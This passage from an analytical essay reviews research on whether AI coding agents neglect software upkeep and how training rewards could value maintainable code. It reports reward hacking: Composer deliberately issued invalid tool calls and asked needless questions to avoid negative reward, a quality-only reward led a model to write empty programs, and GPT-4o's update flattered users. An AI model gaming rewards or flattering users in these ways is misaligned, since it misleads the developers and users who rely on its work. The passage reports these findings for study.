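Disclosed agents did not do more new work overall than people did. Creating infrastructure and extending it, which also adds something new, together made up 41.5 percent of disclosed agents' requests and 41.6 percent of people's. Disclosed agents created new infrastructure much more often because they more often started a separate module where people added to an existing one. Their higher rate of creation is therefore not good evidence for the thesis. Starting separate modules could still make upkeep harder later, if the project ends up with several that do nearly the same job.

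The study did not establish that silent agents and people make different kinds of changes. Some of the same tools, including Copilot and Claude, appear in both agent groups, although Copilot makes up a much larger part of the disclosed group. If training alone pushed agents towards new modules, we would expect to see at least some of that effect even when a developer submits the work. A plausible alternative is that people use the tools differently, since someone who assigns a whole job to an agent may more often ask for something self-contained.

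Agents seem to upgrade versions less often than people do, though the difference could be due to chance. Most of the older bots' requests were upgrades, so developers may see no reason to give this chore to an AI agent. A project can therefore get plenty of this kind of upkeep even if its AI agents do almost none of it.

Maintainers merged silent agents' upgrades 11.6 percentage points less often than people's in the same projects. But Barrak and colleagues inspected ten of these agents' refused upgrades and found that automatic clean-up had closed four as stale and newer updates had replaced three. A low merge rate can therefore reflect how a project manages its queue, even if nobody judged the upgrades to be bad.

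They also compared the quality of 2,645 pairs of requests, one by an agent and one by a person, from the same project and roughly the same time. They looked for six warning signs of waste or poor organisation, such as oversized servers or too many resources defined in one file. Agents introduced at least one in 10.4 percent of their requests and people in 10.3 percent. The odds were 1.02 times as high for agents (95 percent interval 0.83 to 1.25), so a large difference is unlikely. This counts against the behaviour claim for infrastructure code, at least for problems visible in a file as soon as it is written.

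### Before and after Cursor

Counts of pull requests don't show whether a whole project gets easier or harder to maintain. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It dated each adoption from the first commit of a Cursor settings file, and compared these projects with 1,380 that did not adopt Cursor but had similar age, activity and growth beforehand.

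The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much the two groups change. Suppose warnings from an automatic code checker rise from 100 to 150 in projects with Cursor and from 100 to 115 in similar projects without it. The estimated effect is about 30 percent, because 150 is 30 percent more than 115. The method works only if both groups would have changed alike without Cursor. The two groups followed similar paths before adoption, which makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

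Projects gained speed only briefly. Commits rose by 55 percent in the first month and 14.5 percent in the second, after which there was no significant gain. Lines added rose to between three and five times the usual number in the first month and then also fell back. The changes in quality lasted longer:

| Measure | Average change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% (could be chance) |
| Lines added | +28.6% |
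| Warnings from the code checker | +30.3% |
| Code complexity | +41.6% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (could be chance) |

The projects grew and accumulated problems, whereas warnings should have fallen if developers had spent the time they saved on cleaning up. But much of the increase came from growth itself, since twice as much code usually has about twice as many warnings. In a second analysis that accounted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9 percent. Only this smaller rise in complexity suggests that the code was more complicated than what people would have written at the same pace.

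He and colleagues also found that projects with rising complexity and more warnings added less code in later months. This is the capability trap that Repenning and Sterman described in factories, where skipping upkeep first raises output and then lowers it. It probably explains only part of the slowdown, because He and colleagues estimate that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain from Cursor. They think many developers got frustrated and stopped using Cursor. Some of the gain in speed persisted in projects where developers kept editing their Cursor settings, which suggests they were still using it.

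The researchers suggest that the code may be more complex because training puts passing tests ahead of readability. The study cannot test this explanation, because they did not know which models the developers used, and the developers' requests or lighter review could also have made the code more complex. Half the projects had three or fewer contributors, so many probably had nobody to insist on simpler code. The models are also old, and the best current ones wrote code that was much less eroded when Kadam reran SlopCodeBench.

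### A company that set out to double its output

A company can keep developers using a tool that volunteers would drop. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software firm where engineers could use commercial coding tools without a spending limit. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

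The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that using AI increased output 1.46-fold. The rest of the increase came from growth across the whole company, which may or may not have been due to AI.

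This target resembles the pay formulas in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because it rewards the number of items regardless of what each is worth. However, it counts a dependency update and a new feature equally, so it need not favour new work. Developers could have met it by splitting their work into tiny chores, but they did not, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

The table below shows what the extra requests contained, according to their titles and branch names. The growth figures are estimates for the same developers at April 2026 levels of AI use. They come from a less strict version of the analysis, which does not remove all company-wide growth.

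| Type of pull request | Monthly number per developer before the target | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 5.8 | 2.1 times |
| Bug fixes | 2.9 | 2.6 times |
| Maintenance (dependencies, tests, documentation, clean-up) | 3.5 | 1.9 times |
| Unclassified | 8.3 | 1.2 times |
| All, including reverts | 21.2 | 1.8 times |

At this firm, AI increased both feature work and upkeep. Bug fixes and maintenance together rose from 6.4 requests a month to about 14.2, a 2.2-fold increase that matches the growth in features. Within upkeep, maintenance grew slightly less than features, as the thesis would predict, but bug fixes grew the most.

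More fixes could also mean that the new code had more faults. He and colleagues tested this by checking what developers did in the two weeks after merging a pull request written with AI. Developers were more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase, but they were also more likely to open a feature there, by nearly the same amount. The firm also did not revert a larger share of its changes. Both results make it unlikely that the new code had many obvious faults, but they are weak evidence about whether working code will be hard to change later.

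AI tools write more consistent titles than people do, so some of the growth in features and fixes may reflect clearer labels. Among titles that could be classified, AI-written requests were still 8 percentage points more likely to be fixes than human-written ones.

Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in parts of the codebase created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older parts, and that smaller increase could be due to chance. The older parts include a core that the firm first wrote in 2012. Agents may therefore help least with old systems, which usually need the most upkeep. But the newer code also uses more modern languages and tools, and the study could not fully separate the effect of age from that of technology.

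The study covers one enthusiastic firm with generous budgets, and a less favourable workplace would probably see smaller gains. The firm had no part in the analysis, but outsiders cannot check its private records. The study is better evidence that upkeep can keep pace with features than that it usually does.

### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined the same issue on a much larger scale, combining public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tools for more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when that developer was less likely to be using AI too.

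The effect on coding grew with each generation of tools. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50 percent, and the number of releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30 percent.

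Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They describe each step with a production function in which AI output and human effort are hard to substitute for each other. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other, is 0.25 in their estimate. If both inputs start at 1 and carry equal weight, output is

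Y = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the code coming in and H is the human effort available to deal with it. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, because (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. The equal weights are an assumption for this example. Doubling A while H stays at 1 raises output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by just under 26 percent, and no amount of code can raise it by more than 26 percent. Doubling both inputs would double output.

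New apps became more common in most of the four marketplaces in the study, which include Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. A larger share of new apps also failed to find even a small audience. This pattern is what critics of novelty would expect, but it could also arise without biased training, because people will try more ideas when building an app becomes cheap.

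This study provides little direct evidence about upkeep, because a release may contain a new feature, a security repair or both, and the measures do not separate them. Demirer and colleagues could measure code quality only through ratings and downloads. The company records also call for caution, because Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, and other researchers cannot examine its internal data. The large effects on commits could partly reflect developers adopting a tool just as they started a busy project, although matching on earlier activity and tests with non-AI tools reduce that concern.

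### When reviewers become the limit

For maintainers, the gap between writing code and releasing it is a queue of changes to review. At the firm with the doubling target, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Meanwhile, the share that automatic reviewers covered rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Even so, changes written with AI took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same developers.

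Reviewing is a form of upkeep, because it keeps unclear code out of a project and spreads knowledge of how the project works. Agents can therefore reduce the upkeep a project gets even if they submit only repairs. He et al. cite research in which AI-assisted work left more of the maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers.

Individual cases range from hostile to smooth. One project owner, quoted by Nakashima and colleagues, criticised a pull request written with Claude Code, promised to "name and shame such contributions with the SLOP badge", and closed it. In another case, a contributor apologised for the size of an agent's pull request, promised to split it up and closed it.

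Qi and colleagues describe a case in which maintainers of Cal.com, an open-source calendar service, readily accepted an agent's upkeep work. The agent, Devin, reported that one function took about six seconds on a large calendar, and proposed a version that it said took 70 milliseconds, along with a performance test. A maintainer replied within three minutes and asked for a stricter limit in the test. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it about an hour after Devin had opened it. Nobody reported measuring the speed again. The preventive work looked useful, but checking Devin's claim properly would have taken the maintainers more time.

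The same shortage could delay security repairs. For example, an agent might find security flaws in other people's software and report them to the maintainers, but most of the flaws could still be unrepaired months later.

Finding a hidden flaw before an attacker does is the first step of preventive upkeep, so agents that find many flaws but leave them unrepaired are not necessarily biased toward new work. Maintainers have to do much of the rest. They must confirm that the flaw is real, make sure a repair does not break anything, and release it to users. If a small team can do this for ten flaws a month and receives a hundred reports, its backlog grows by ninety a month.

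Sending a tested patch with every report would help distinguish between the two explanations. If maintainers rejected most of the patches as faulty, the problem would be the agents' repair skills, and better training might solve it. If good patches waited as long as bare reports, the limit would be the maintainers' time, and rewarding agents for more repairs would only lengthen the queue.

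## Training on users' clicks and accepted edits

Companies that sell coding tools collect users' reactions to code changes privately, and some now train models on them. These reactions far outnumber maintainers' public decisions to merge or refuse a change. Many of the users will have to maintain the code, so AI developers could learn more about upkeep from their reactions than from votes on a public website, if the reactions did not come so soon after the change.

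### A chatbot that pleased its users too much

The best-documented failure of training on user feedback involved a general chatbot, not a coding agent. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

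OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals. The update described in the post added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

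The checks before release did not prevent this. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the users' reactions. The trial was poorly suited to finding the problem, because such trials rely partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that had helped to train the model.

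OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when trial results look good, and to take hands-on testing more seriously. A few days earlier, OpenAI had said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed other things, such as how the model used memory, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates their effects. The case also doesn't involve upkeep. It shows only that people can approve of an answer that serves them badly later, and that a company can miss this if it checks a model with the same kind of approval it used for training.

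### When a suggestion is worth showing

Code editors collect a simpler signal. While a programmer types, the Tab model in the Cursor editor suggests the next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. According to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), Cursor trained this model directly on acceptances and rejections, drawing on more than 400 million requests a day. RLinf, a team that builds software for reinforcement learning, made an open version. Its editor plug-in records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so it counts a careful restructuring as rejected if the programmer spends twelve seconds reading it.

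Suppose the reward is +a for an accepted suggestion, −b for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

p·a − (1 − p)·b

Suppose a model earns a reward of a when a user accepts its suggestion, loses b when the user rejects it, and gets zero when it shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is above zero when p > b / (a + b). With made-up values of a = 2 and b = 1, the threshold is one third, so the model does best to show a suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance and hold back one with a 20 percent chance. If developers raise the penalty to 2, the threshold rises to one half.

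A reward like this trains a model to hold back as well as to suggest edits, which suggests that user feedback doesn't always favour more code. GitHub Copilot's developers also train for restraint, though less directly. In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) describe a reward based on a language model's pass or fail verdict on each suggestion. They revised the judging model's instructions over 24 rounds to make its verdicts better match what users had accepted and rejected. When the reference answer is to change nothing, the model being trained passes only if it suggests nothing.

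The threshold can still work against upkeep, because every accepted suggestion gets the same reward regardless of how useful it is. Suppose a user would accept a completion of the current line 40 percent of the time, but would accept a merger of two duplicate functions only 20 percent of the time because they are busy with something else. With a threshold of one third, the model learns to offer the completion but not the merger, even if the merger would save hours of work next year.

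Figures from Copilot make this plausible. Before the latest change, users dismissed 2.4 percent of suggestions shown as "ghost text", which inserts code in place, and 6.9 percent of other suggestions, which include replacing and deleting existing lines. Gong and colleagues note that ghost text is less intrusive, so the display may explain the difference. Even so, training on dismissals alone would still reward a model for adding code. In a small survey, one user complained that the tool restored text they had deleted.

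However, the new Copilot model corrects code in some places where the old system would have added to it. The old system always ran a separate code-completion model first. In one example, a programmer writing a program about feeding penguins types "Fa". The old system extends this to "FastingPenguin", while the new model changes it to "Fish".

Clicks also reflect things unrelated to the code. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) report that professional developers accepted 4.9 percent of suggestions that appeared without a delay and 18.6 percent when the tool adjusted the delay to their recent behaviour. At Copilot, Gong and colleagues left the model unchanged and reduced dismissals by 22 percent by not showing ignored suggestions again in another form.

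### Counting the code that users keep

A user may accept a suggestion and delete it a moment later, so Copilot's developers also count how many accepted characters users have not undone after 30 seconds and after five minutes. Gong and colleagues point out that longer suggestions can raise this count even if users keep the same share of them. A suggestion that only deletes code presumably adds nothing to the count.

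The character count is not part of the training reward, but it influenced the training. An early version of the new model reduced both accepted suggestions and retained characters. The team added examples of longer, more complete suggestions and a completeness check, and the average insertion grew from 38 to 59 characters. This was a reasonable way to fix suggestions that stopped too early. But most of the versions the team rejected in this phase had also lowered accepted suggestions or retained characters, and a model that did the same job in less code could fail a check on retained characters.

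*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that trains a code-completion tool on the code users end up with. When the tool makes a suggestion, the system records the text before and after the cursor, then tracks what the user writes between them. Once the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system treats whatever is in the gap as the right answer. A second language model trims this to the length of a normal suggestion, and the developers train on the result. Over five months, the acceptance rate for the tool's suggestions inside the company rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent.

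This method can pick up improvements that users make by hand, but it misses much of upkeep. If a user restructures the surrounding code, the recording stops. Dong and colleagues also treat deletions and comments as moments when the tool should stay silent. That is sensible for a tool that can only insert text, but it gives the model no practice in removing or documenting code. They acknowledge that the final code may be a quick hack rather than the best solution. Their two measures of success, the acceptance rate and the share of code that the AI wrote, would not distinguish between the two.

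### Training an agent on live use

Cursor has since applied live training to Composer, an agent that carries out whole tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company releases a version of the model, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it on benchmarks to catch any decline. It can release a new version every five hours.

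In a trial with Composer 1.5, this training increased the measure of edits that persist in the codebase by 2.28 percent and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 percent. Jackson and colleagues don't say how long an edit had to last. These small gains suggest that users got more of what they wanted, but they aren't evidence that the code became easier to change.

Composer also learned two ways to game the reward. One involved tool calls, which are an agent's requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded examples that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as bad examples.

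Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. Making no edit is better than making one with an expected reward below zero, as the earlier inequality shows. This could be a serious problem for upkeep, because restructuring a module that many files depend on is a risky edit. But Jackson and colleagues attribute the behavior to a quirk in their particular reward, and do not report which kinds of edit disappeared.

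Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulated training, because real users are trying to get something done. That is convincing for broken tool calls and needless questions, but less so for code that works today though it will be hard to change, since users have nothing to complain about yet. Jackson and colleagues mention that models can game a complexity measure by splitting code into artificially small functions, and a user in a hurry may not object to that.

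Live feedback is only part of Composer's training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a large stage of reinforcement learning on simulated tasks that rewards correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, with extra rewards for coding style. Cursor also tests whether the model edits code when it should only answer a question, and separately tests the quality of the model's code and comments. These rewards and tests could encourage maintainable code even if users' reactions do not.

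Other training tasks lean towards new work. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one kind, in which an agent first removes a feature from a working project without breaking the rest. The training task is to rebuild that feature, and tests determine the reward. Removing code cleanly is a useful upkeep skill, but here it only sets up the task.

### What each signal can register

Cursor also tracks what happens to its agents' code after the user's first reaction. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes a measure called Keep Rate, the share of an agent's changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Cursor uses it to compare versions of its harness. It also has a language model read the user's next message for signs of satisfaction. A pasted error report counts as a failure, and moving on to the next feature counts as a strong sign of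 success.

The table compares these signals, with a week as an example of a longer interval.

| Signal | Delay after the change | What it can register | Upkeep that may leave a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or dismissing a suggestion | Seconds | Whether the edit looks right and comes at a good moment | Small corrections that a user can check at a glance |
| Characters kept | 30 seconds and 5 minutes | How much added text the user has not undone | Added tests and comments, but not deletions |
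| Complaint in the next message | Usually within an hour | Failures and annoyances that the user notices | Repairs that do not work, and refactoring that breaks something or that the user did not want |
| Edit still present after a week | A week | Whether anyone has had a reason to change the code | Repairs that fail in ordinary use within days |

Corrective upkeep is the easiest kind to detect from user feedback, because a user who asked for a repair will usually try it. Users will probably also complain if an agent updates an outside package and the program stops working, but few will complain that an agent didn't update a package they never mentioned. Preventive upkeep is even harder to detect. In the Norwegian tax rate example, a user would accept either the hard-coded patch or the tidy one without comment, and either would probably still be in the code a week later.

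Survival is also hard to interpret. Code may last because it is good, because nobody uses it, or because people are afraid to change it, and good code disappears when its owners retire a feature. *Agent-Generated Code Churns Faster* (2026), which summarises a study of 110,000 pull requests, reports that only about half of the code people added, and even less of the code agents added, was unchanged after three days. If people revise half of their code that quickly, much of the change is probably ordinary development rather than correcting mistakes. The comparison with agents is also uncertain because the projects differed. About 75 percent of the pull requests by OpenAI's agent Codex went to projects with no GitHub stars, compared with 41 percent of people's, and young personal projects may change faster.

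The delay matters most for shortcuts that rarely cause trouble. Suppose a shortcut has a 1 percent chance each day of causing its first problem. Of 10,000 such shortcuts, about 4 will cause a problem within an hour, 680 within a week and 5,950 within 90 days. A reward based on the first hour would miss nearly all of these problems, and the four complaints would be hard to pick out from complaints about other things.

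Cursor could wait 90 days for a better signal, but its live training method depends on fresh data. Jackson and colleagues want feedback on the same version of the model they are training, because older data makes training harder and increases the risk of over-optimising. At one version every five hours, feedback that took 90 days would be about a model roughly 430 versions old. By then, the user or other agents may also have changed the same code many times, and Cursor would have to work out which change caused any problem.

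A user's acceptance of an edit may be becoming less informative. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the share of Cursor users who let agents commit code without a manual step rose from 10 to about 40 percent in one month. If nobody has looked at an edit, accepting it shows only that the user trusts the agent.

### Work on slower feedback

Several teams want to learn from slower feedback. Dong and colleagues currently follow users for minutes to hours and plan to extend this to days or weeks, though they expect it will then be hard to tell which suggestion led to the final code. Jackson and colleagues expect users to respond less often as agents take on longer tasks, but to judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should make the feedback clearer, though a judgment after a few hours still comes long before the next change in the tax rate.

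*Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) includes an algorithm for connecting late outcomes with earlier actions. When a problem is resolved without explicit user feedback, the system picks an earlier event from its log, infers from the outcome whether that event helped, and updates its learning rule. It skips the update if it finds no matching event or has already counted the one it finds. A similar method could in principle credit an agent for a clean-up that made a later repair easy, but it would have to find the right clean-up among months of changes.

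We found no study that measures how training on user feedback, fast or slow, affects upkeep. Cursor is in a good position to run one, because it produces many versions of the same model. It could take versions from before and after a few weeks of live training, plus a control version trained on simulated tasks for those weeks, and have them all extend the same programs, as in SlopCodeBench. A separate agent would then make the same further changes to all the extended programs.

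## What an objective that values upkeep would need

Neither users' quick reactions nor tests of a single change measure whether an edit makes later work easier. The experiments and field studies suggest what a better training objective would need:

- The training tasks would include preventive upkeep, such as refactoring and updating outside packages.
- An agent would lose reward for breaking earlier behaviour, since later agents in SWE-Maintain rarely recovered from such failures.
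- The reward would depend on how later tasks go on the agent's code, since code metrics predict this poorly.
- An agent would get credit for removing things nobody needs, and for leaving sound code alone.
- People would decide what deserves keeping.

### An illustrative reward

A simple formula can combine several of these requirements. Suppose the reward for a patch is

R = S + 2(F − F0) − B

S is 1 if the patch does what the user asked and 0 if it doesn't. F is the share of later tasks that agents complete starting from the patched code, and F0 is the share they complete starting from the original code. B is the share of earlier tests that the patch breaks. The weight of 2 amounts to assuming two more tasks will follow, each worth as much as the current one.

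Let F0 be 0.60. In the table, patch A is a quick fix, patch B is a more careful version of the same fix, and patch C doesn't address the request but repairs a badly organised module.

| Patch | S | F | B | R | Reward from testing only the requested change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 1.04 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| No change | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

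A test of the requested change can't distinguish A from B, and it gives C no credit. EvoScore, the running average of test results in SWE-CI, also depends on later progress. But F0 is measured on the same later tasks, starting from the original code, so the formula can separate the effect of the patch from the difficulty of the tasks.

The weight limits how much an agent can earn by tidying up instead of doing what the user asked. Even a clean-up that raised F to 1 would earn only 0.80, less than the 1 point for doing the request and leaving F unchanged. With a weight of 3, the same clean-up would earn 1.20, so the agent would earn more by ignoring the request. Owners could set the weight to zero for a program they need for one evening. A much higher weight makes sense for a payment system with fifty changes ahead, but only if a separate rule requires the agent to do the requested task.

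The penalty for broken tests is too mild. An agent that breaks 50 of 1,000 tests loses 0.05, although a maintainer would almost certainly refuse the patch. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a stricter reward. Its task descriptions list both what must change and what must not. The agent gets partial credit for each requirement, but a single regression reduces the reward to zero, so Patch A would earn nothing.

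A strict rule would penalise the agent for deleting an unused feature, because the deletion makes that feature's tests fail. Somebody with the authority to retire the feature has to remove its tests first, or the agent will learn never to delete anything that has tests. Training also needs some tasks in which the right answer is to change nothing, such as a bug report about behaviour the developers intended. On those tasks, S would be 1 only if the agent left the code alone.

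### The cost of measuring later success

Measuring F is expensive, because every later task is a separate agent run that may succeed or fail partly by luck. If agents try n later tasks on each patch, the standard error of the difference in F, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

√( F_A(1 − F_A)/n + F_B(1 − F_B)/n )

With 20 tasks per patch, the standard error is about 0.16, which is larger than the true difference of 0.12 between A and B. The formula would rank the worse patch higher about one time in six. Reducing the standard error to 0.03, a quarter of the difference, takes about 540 tasks per patch.

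Training multiplies this cost. If the agent makes eight attempts at each task, running 540 later tasks for each attempt adds 4,320 runs. A checkpoint in SlopCodeBench cost roughly a dollar. At that price per run, one pass through a training set of 3,200 tasks would cost about $14 million. With 20 later tasks per attempt, it would cost about $500,000.

Developers need fewer later tasks if they use the same ones for every patch, because easy and hard tasks then affect all the patches alike. Suppose agents complete 45 of 100 later tasks on both patches, 5 only on A and 17 only on B. Testing both patches on the same set of about 230 tasks then gives the same precision as testing each on a different set of 540. Developers can also choose later tasks that depend on the code the agent changed. If that doubles the difference in F, a quarter as many tasks are enough to detect it.

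Training also doesn't need to rank every pair of patches reliably, because it averages over thousands of tasks. With 20 later tasks, the better patch still scores higher about five times out of six. A developer with a fixed budget would therefore probably learn more from a rough measurement on many training tasks than from a precise one on a few. F0 requires no extra measurement if the algorithm compares each attempt with the group's average, because subtracting the same number from all eight rewards leaves the comparison unchanged.

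The noise still does some damage. If all eight patches are equally good, GRPO should learn nothing from them, but with a noisy F it reinforces whichever ones scored higher by chance. Because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, it gives these chance differences as much weight as real ones. Measuring F for a few thousand patches and training a reward model to predict it for the rest would take less compute. Work by Paul and colleagues suggests that reward models can learn to recognise maintainable code, although theirs learned from merged changes and not from the results of later tasks.

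### Rewarding code that passes a quality check

Developers could avoid the later tasks altogether by rewarding qualities that a program can check at once. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, tried this with a method called REAL. Their reward is

α × quality + (1 − α) × share of tests passed

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. Quality is 1 if an automatic checker finds no defects and 0 otherwise, and code that doesn't run gets −1. For maintainability, they used MyPy, a program that looks for missing or inconsistent type annotations in Python, the labels that tell readers and tools what kind of data a function expects. For security, they wrote their own checker.

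In early experiments that rewarded quality alone, a model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments, because empty code has no defects. Kadam cites another case in which practically empty output got a perfect maintainability index. A quality reward therefore needs a test of whether the code does its job.

Yao and colleagues then trained the same models with different rewards. The table shows the percentage of test problems that their 7-billion-parameter model solved by each standard. The general problems are programming puzzles that MyPy checked for maintainability. The database problems require code that retrieves records without allowing SQL injection, an attack in which a user's input changes the command sent to the database.

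| Training reward | General: passes tests | General: passes quality check | General: passes both | Database: passes tests | Database: passes quality check | Database: passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.0 | 15.8 | 10.8 | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 |
| Tests only | 66.7 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Quality only | 56.5 | 94.4 | 54.1 | 63.5 | 100.0 | 63.5 |
| Tests and quality | 66.7 | 92.3 | 62.0 | 85.9 | 100.0 | 85.9 |

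This is a small version of the experiment needed to test the causal claim, in which only the reward differs. On the general problems, training on tests alone hardly changed the pass rate on the maintainability check. The model already wrote code that failed the check, and the reward did not penalize this. On the database problems, training on tests alone reduced the share of secure answers, which the tests did not measure, from 88.2 to 5.9 percent. For the two smaller models, the share fell from 54 to 5 percent and from 46 to 8 percent.

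Preventive upkeep should remove hidden faults such as injection flaws, so the database result is strong evidence that a test-based reward can make a model neglect something the tests don't cover. The result also fits the multitask model, in which workers shift effort to whatever the employer measures. Adding the quality check to the reward reversed the loss, and the model passed the tests on only one fewer problem out of 85.

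The result may not carry over to agents on real projects. The programs were short, the models had at most 7 billion parameters, and there were only 85 database problems. The same checkers produced the reward and judged the results, so part of the improvement in maintainability may just come from the model learning to add type annotations. The results don't show that the code became easier to change.

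Kadam ran a similar test on two newer models, with a reward that combined tests and warnings from code checkers. He compared the trained models with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several answers and a ranking program picks the one with the fewest warnings. At four model calls per task, training with this reward and two other kinds of training reduced maintainability warnings by 2.5 to 6.7 per thousand lines more than best-of-n sampling did. But people who rated the code on a five-point scale scored it only 0.02 to 0.07 points higher, well within the 0.26 margin of error.

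Most other methods do poorly in the same comparison. Kadam tested 66 published techniques for improving the quality of generated code, including special prompts, automatic reviewers and further training. Of these, 51 had higher average scores than a single attempt. Against best-of-n, only one was clearly better on its main target, 22 were clearly worse and 43 showed no clear difference. Chance alone would produce about two wins in 66 comparisons.

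Best-of-n can pick a cleaner answer only if the model sometimes writes one, so its success suggests that models can often write cleaner answers but have no incentive to. If so, the choice of quality measure matters more than the technique that applies it. But all 66 comparisons used one model and short tasks, and only 15 of the techniques were aimed at readability or maintainability. Studies also rarely check whether improving one kind of quality leads to neglect of others. Of the 628 that Kadam reviewed, only 70 measured any kind of quality besides the one the technique was meant to improve.

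### Training on linked changes

A few recent systems train agents to make changes that depend on each other, or help them do so. *WEAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searches a project's history for related pull requests, such as those that together made up one feature or migration, and works out which ones depend on others. It then undoes them all, and the agent has to write a single patch that does the whole job. The collection has 3,200 training tasks and 300 test tasks in six programming languages.

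The reward gives most weight to a measure called Graph Credit, under which a change can't earn more credit than the changes it depends on. Suppose a job has three changes, each building on the one before, and the agent's patch passes 50 percent of the tests for the first, 100 percent for the second and 80 percent for the third. The plain average is 77 percent, but Graph Credit gives each change 50 percent because the second and third depend on the first, which is unfinished.

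The full reward is 0.5 times Graph Credit, plus 0.25 for solving the whole task, plus 0.15 times the share of new tests passed, minus 0.1 times a penalty for regressions. Li and colleagues trained two models on examples, then applied reinforcement learning with different rewards. The full reward raised the share of tasks solved by 3.7 percentage points for the smaller model and 4.3 for the larger. An all-or-nothing reward added at most 0.7 points, because agents rarely solved a whole task. The gains from the full reward carried over to SWE-bench Verified, where they were 3.2 and 4.2 points.

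Developers can therefore train agents on linked changes, and partial credit helps a lot. But this reward gives no credit for maintainability. The agent returns one patch and never has to build on it, so five hard-coded copies that pass every test earn the full reward. Regressions stayed below 2.3 percent under every reward Li and colleagues tried, so it is unclear what the penalty contributed.

Developers could adapt these tasks by giving the agent the changes one at a time. The later changes would then supply F without months of real use. Long sequences are hard to find, though. Jin and colleagues could not build chains of more than five bugs from existing benchmarks, but even in these short chains, success on individual bugs fell by up to 70 percent at the deepest positions. They also warn that some later tests require details that no earlier issue mentions, the same flaw OpenAI found in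 SWE-bench Verified. Such tests lower F for reasons unrelated to upkeep.

*CoReMem* (2026) applies an idea close to the one behind F to an agent's notes instead of its code. It has agents work through successive tasks on one project and values each part of the notes from one task by how much it saves on the next. The most valuable parts were references to places in the code and to checks that an agent can run. Good documentation contains much the same things, so a similar method could give an agent credit for writing it.

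Even a good measure of F gives only one number for a patch that may have taken hundreds of steps. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which reviews practical experience with rewards for coding agents, treats working out which steps deserve credit as a problem for future research.

### Points for repairing hidden faults

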